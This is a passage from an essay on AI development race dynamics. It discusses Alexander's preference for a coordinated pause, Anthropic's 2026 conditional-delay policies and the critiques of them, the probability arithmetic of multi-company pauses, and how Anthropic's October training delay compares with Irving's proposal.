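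Alexander answered Buterin on X. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. His second is for the most careful companies to work one out among themselves, though he accepts some risk that they will fail. Pace describes Alexander's analogies as being about supporting the lesser of two evil companies in a race to extinction, and says he finds the position deeply distasteful.

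The reply shows that Alexander prefers a bargain to a race, but there is still disagreement about what companies should do before they reach a bargain. Under Plan C, a careful company needs a lead, so until there is a bargain it has to develop AI about as fast as the rivals it distrusts.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Since February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has promised a delay only while the company has a significant lead, so its restraint depends on its rivals. The policy argues that a pause by one developer alone could leave the world "less safe", which is also Alexander's main argument. The promise resembles his idea of burning the lead, except that it covers one company instead of a group.

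Stopping only when it has a lead makes sense for Anthropic if the aim is to delay the first dangerous system, since a developer with no lead can't do that alone. It makes less sense if each developer's system adds its own risk, because Anthropic's system would still add risk when a rival was level with it. To justify going ahead in that case, Anthropic has to claim that its presence at the frontier reduces the risk from other companies by more than its own system adds.

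Another problem arises if several companies adopt the same rule. Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI are level, that both are four months ahead of everyone else, and that each promises to delay only while it has a lead of its own. Neither leads the other, so neither has to delay, even though together they could delay the system by four months. A rule based on their joint lead would cover this case, but each would need to know that the other was following it.

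In June Anthropic set a different condition, that several leading developers stop together and can verify it. Tech Trenches took this to mean that every rival must stop, and called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of them never would. Arithmetic gives this some support. If five rivals each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five will agree is only 33%. The chance that at least three will agree is 94%, but if only three do, the other two could undo much of what the pause achieved.

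The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is harsher in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*. He says that the company wants people to discuss an "option" that it doesn't plan to take and probably never will, and that it will keep pointing to less cautious developers, or to China, to justify rushing ahead. He calls this rhetoric that requires no sacrifice and is well timed for the stock market listing.

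The training delay that Anthropic disclosed in October is some evidence against the charge that it will only talk about slowing down. Anthropic had no significant lead on public benchmarks when the delay began in November, and it didn't require any rival to stop, so it seems to have done more than either of its stated conditions required. Tech Trenches still objects that, although the company no longer makes slowing down depend on rivals, it can end the delay whenever it decides that it is satisfied.

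The delay is close to the weaker form of Irving's proposal, in which a company stops its frontier training runs, continues smaller research and moves staff to safety work. The main difference is that Anthropic will decide in January based on its own safety progress, whereas the company in Irving's proposal would also consider whether anyone had followed. If Anthropic said what OpenAI or Google would have to do for it to wait longer, they would know what they could gain by slowing down.
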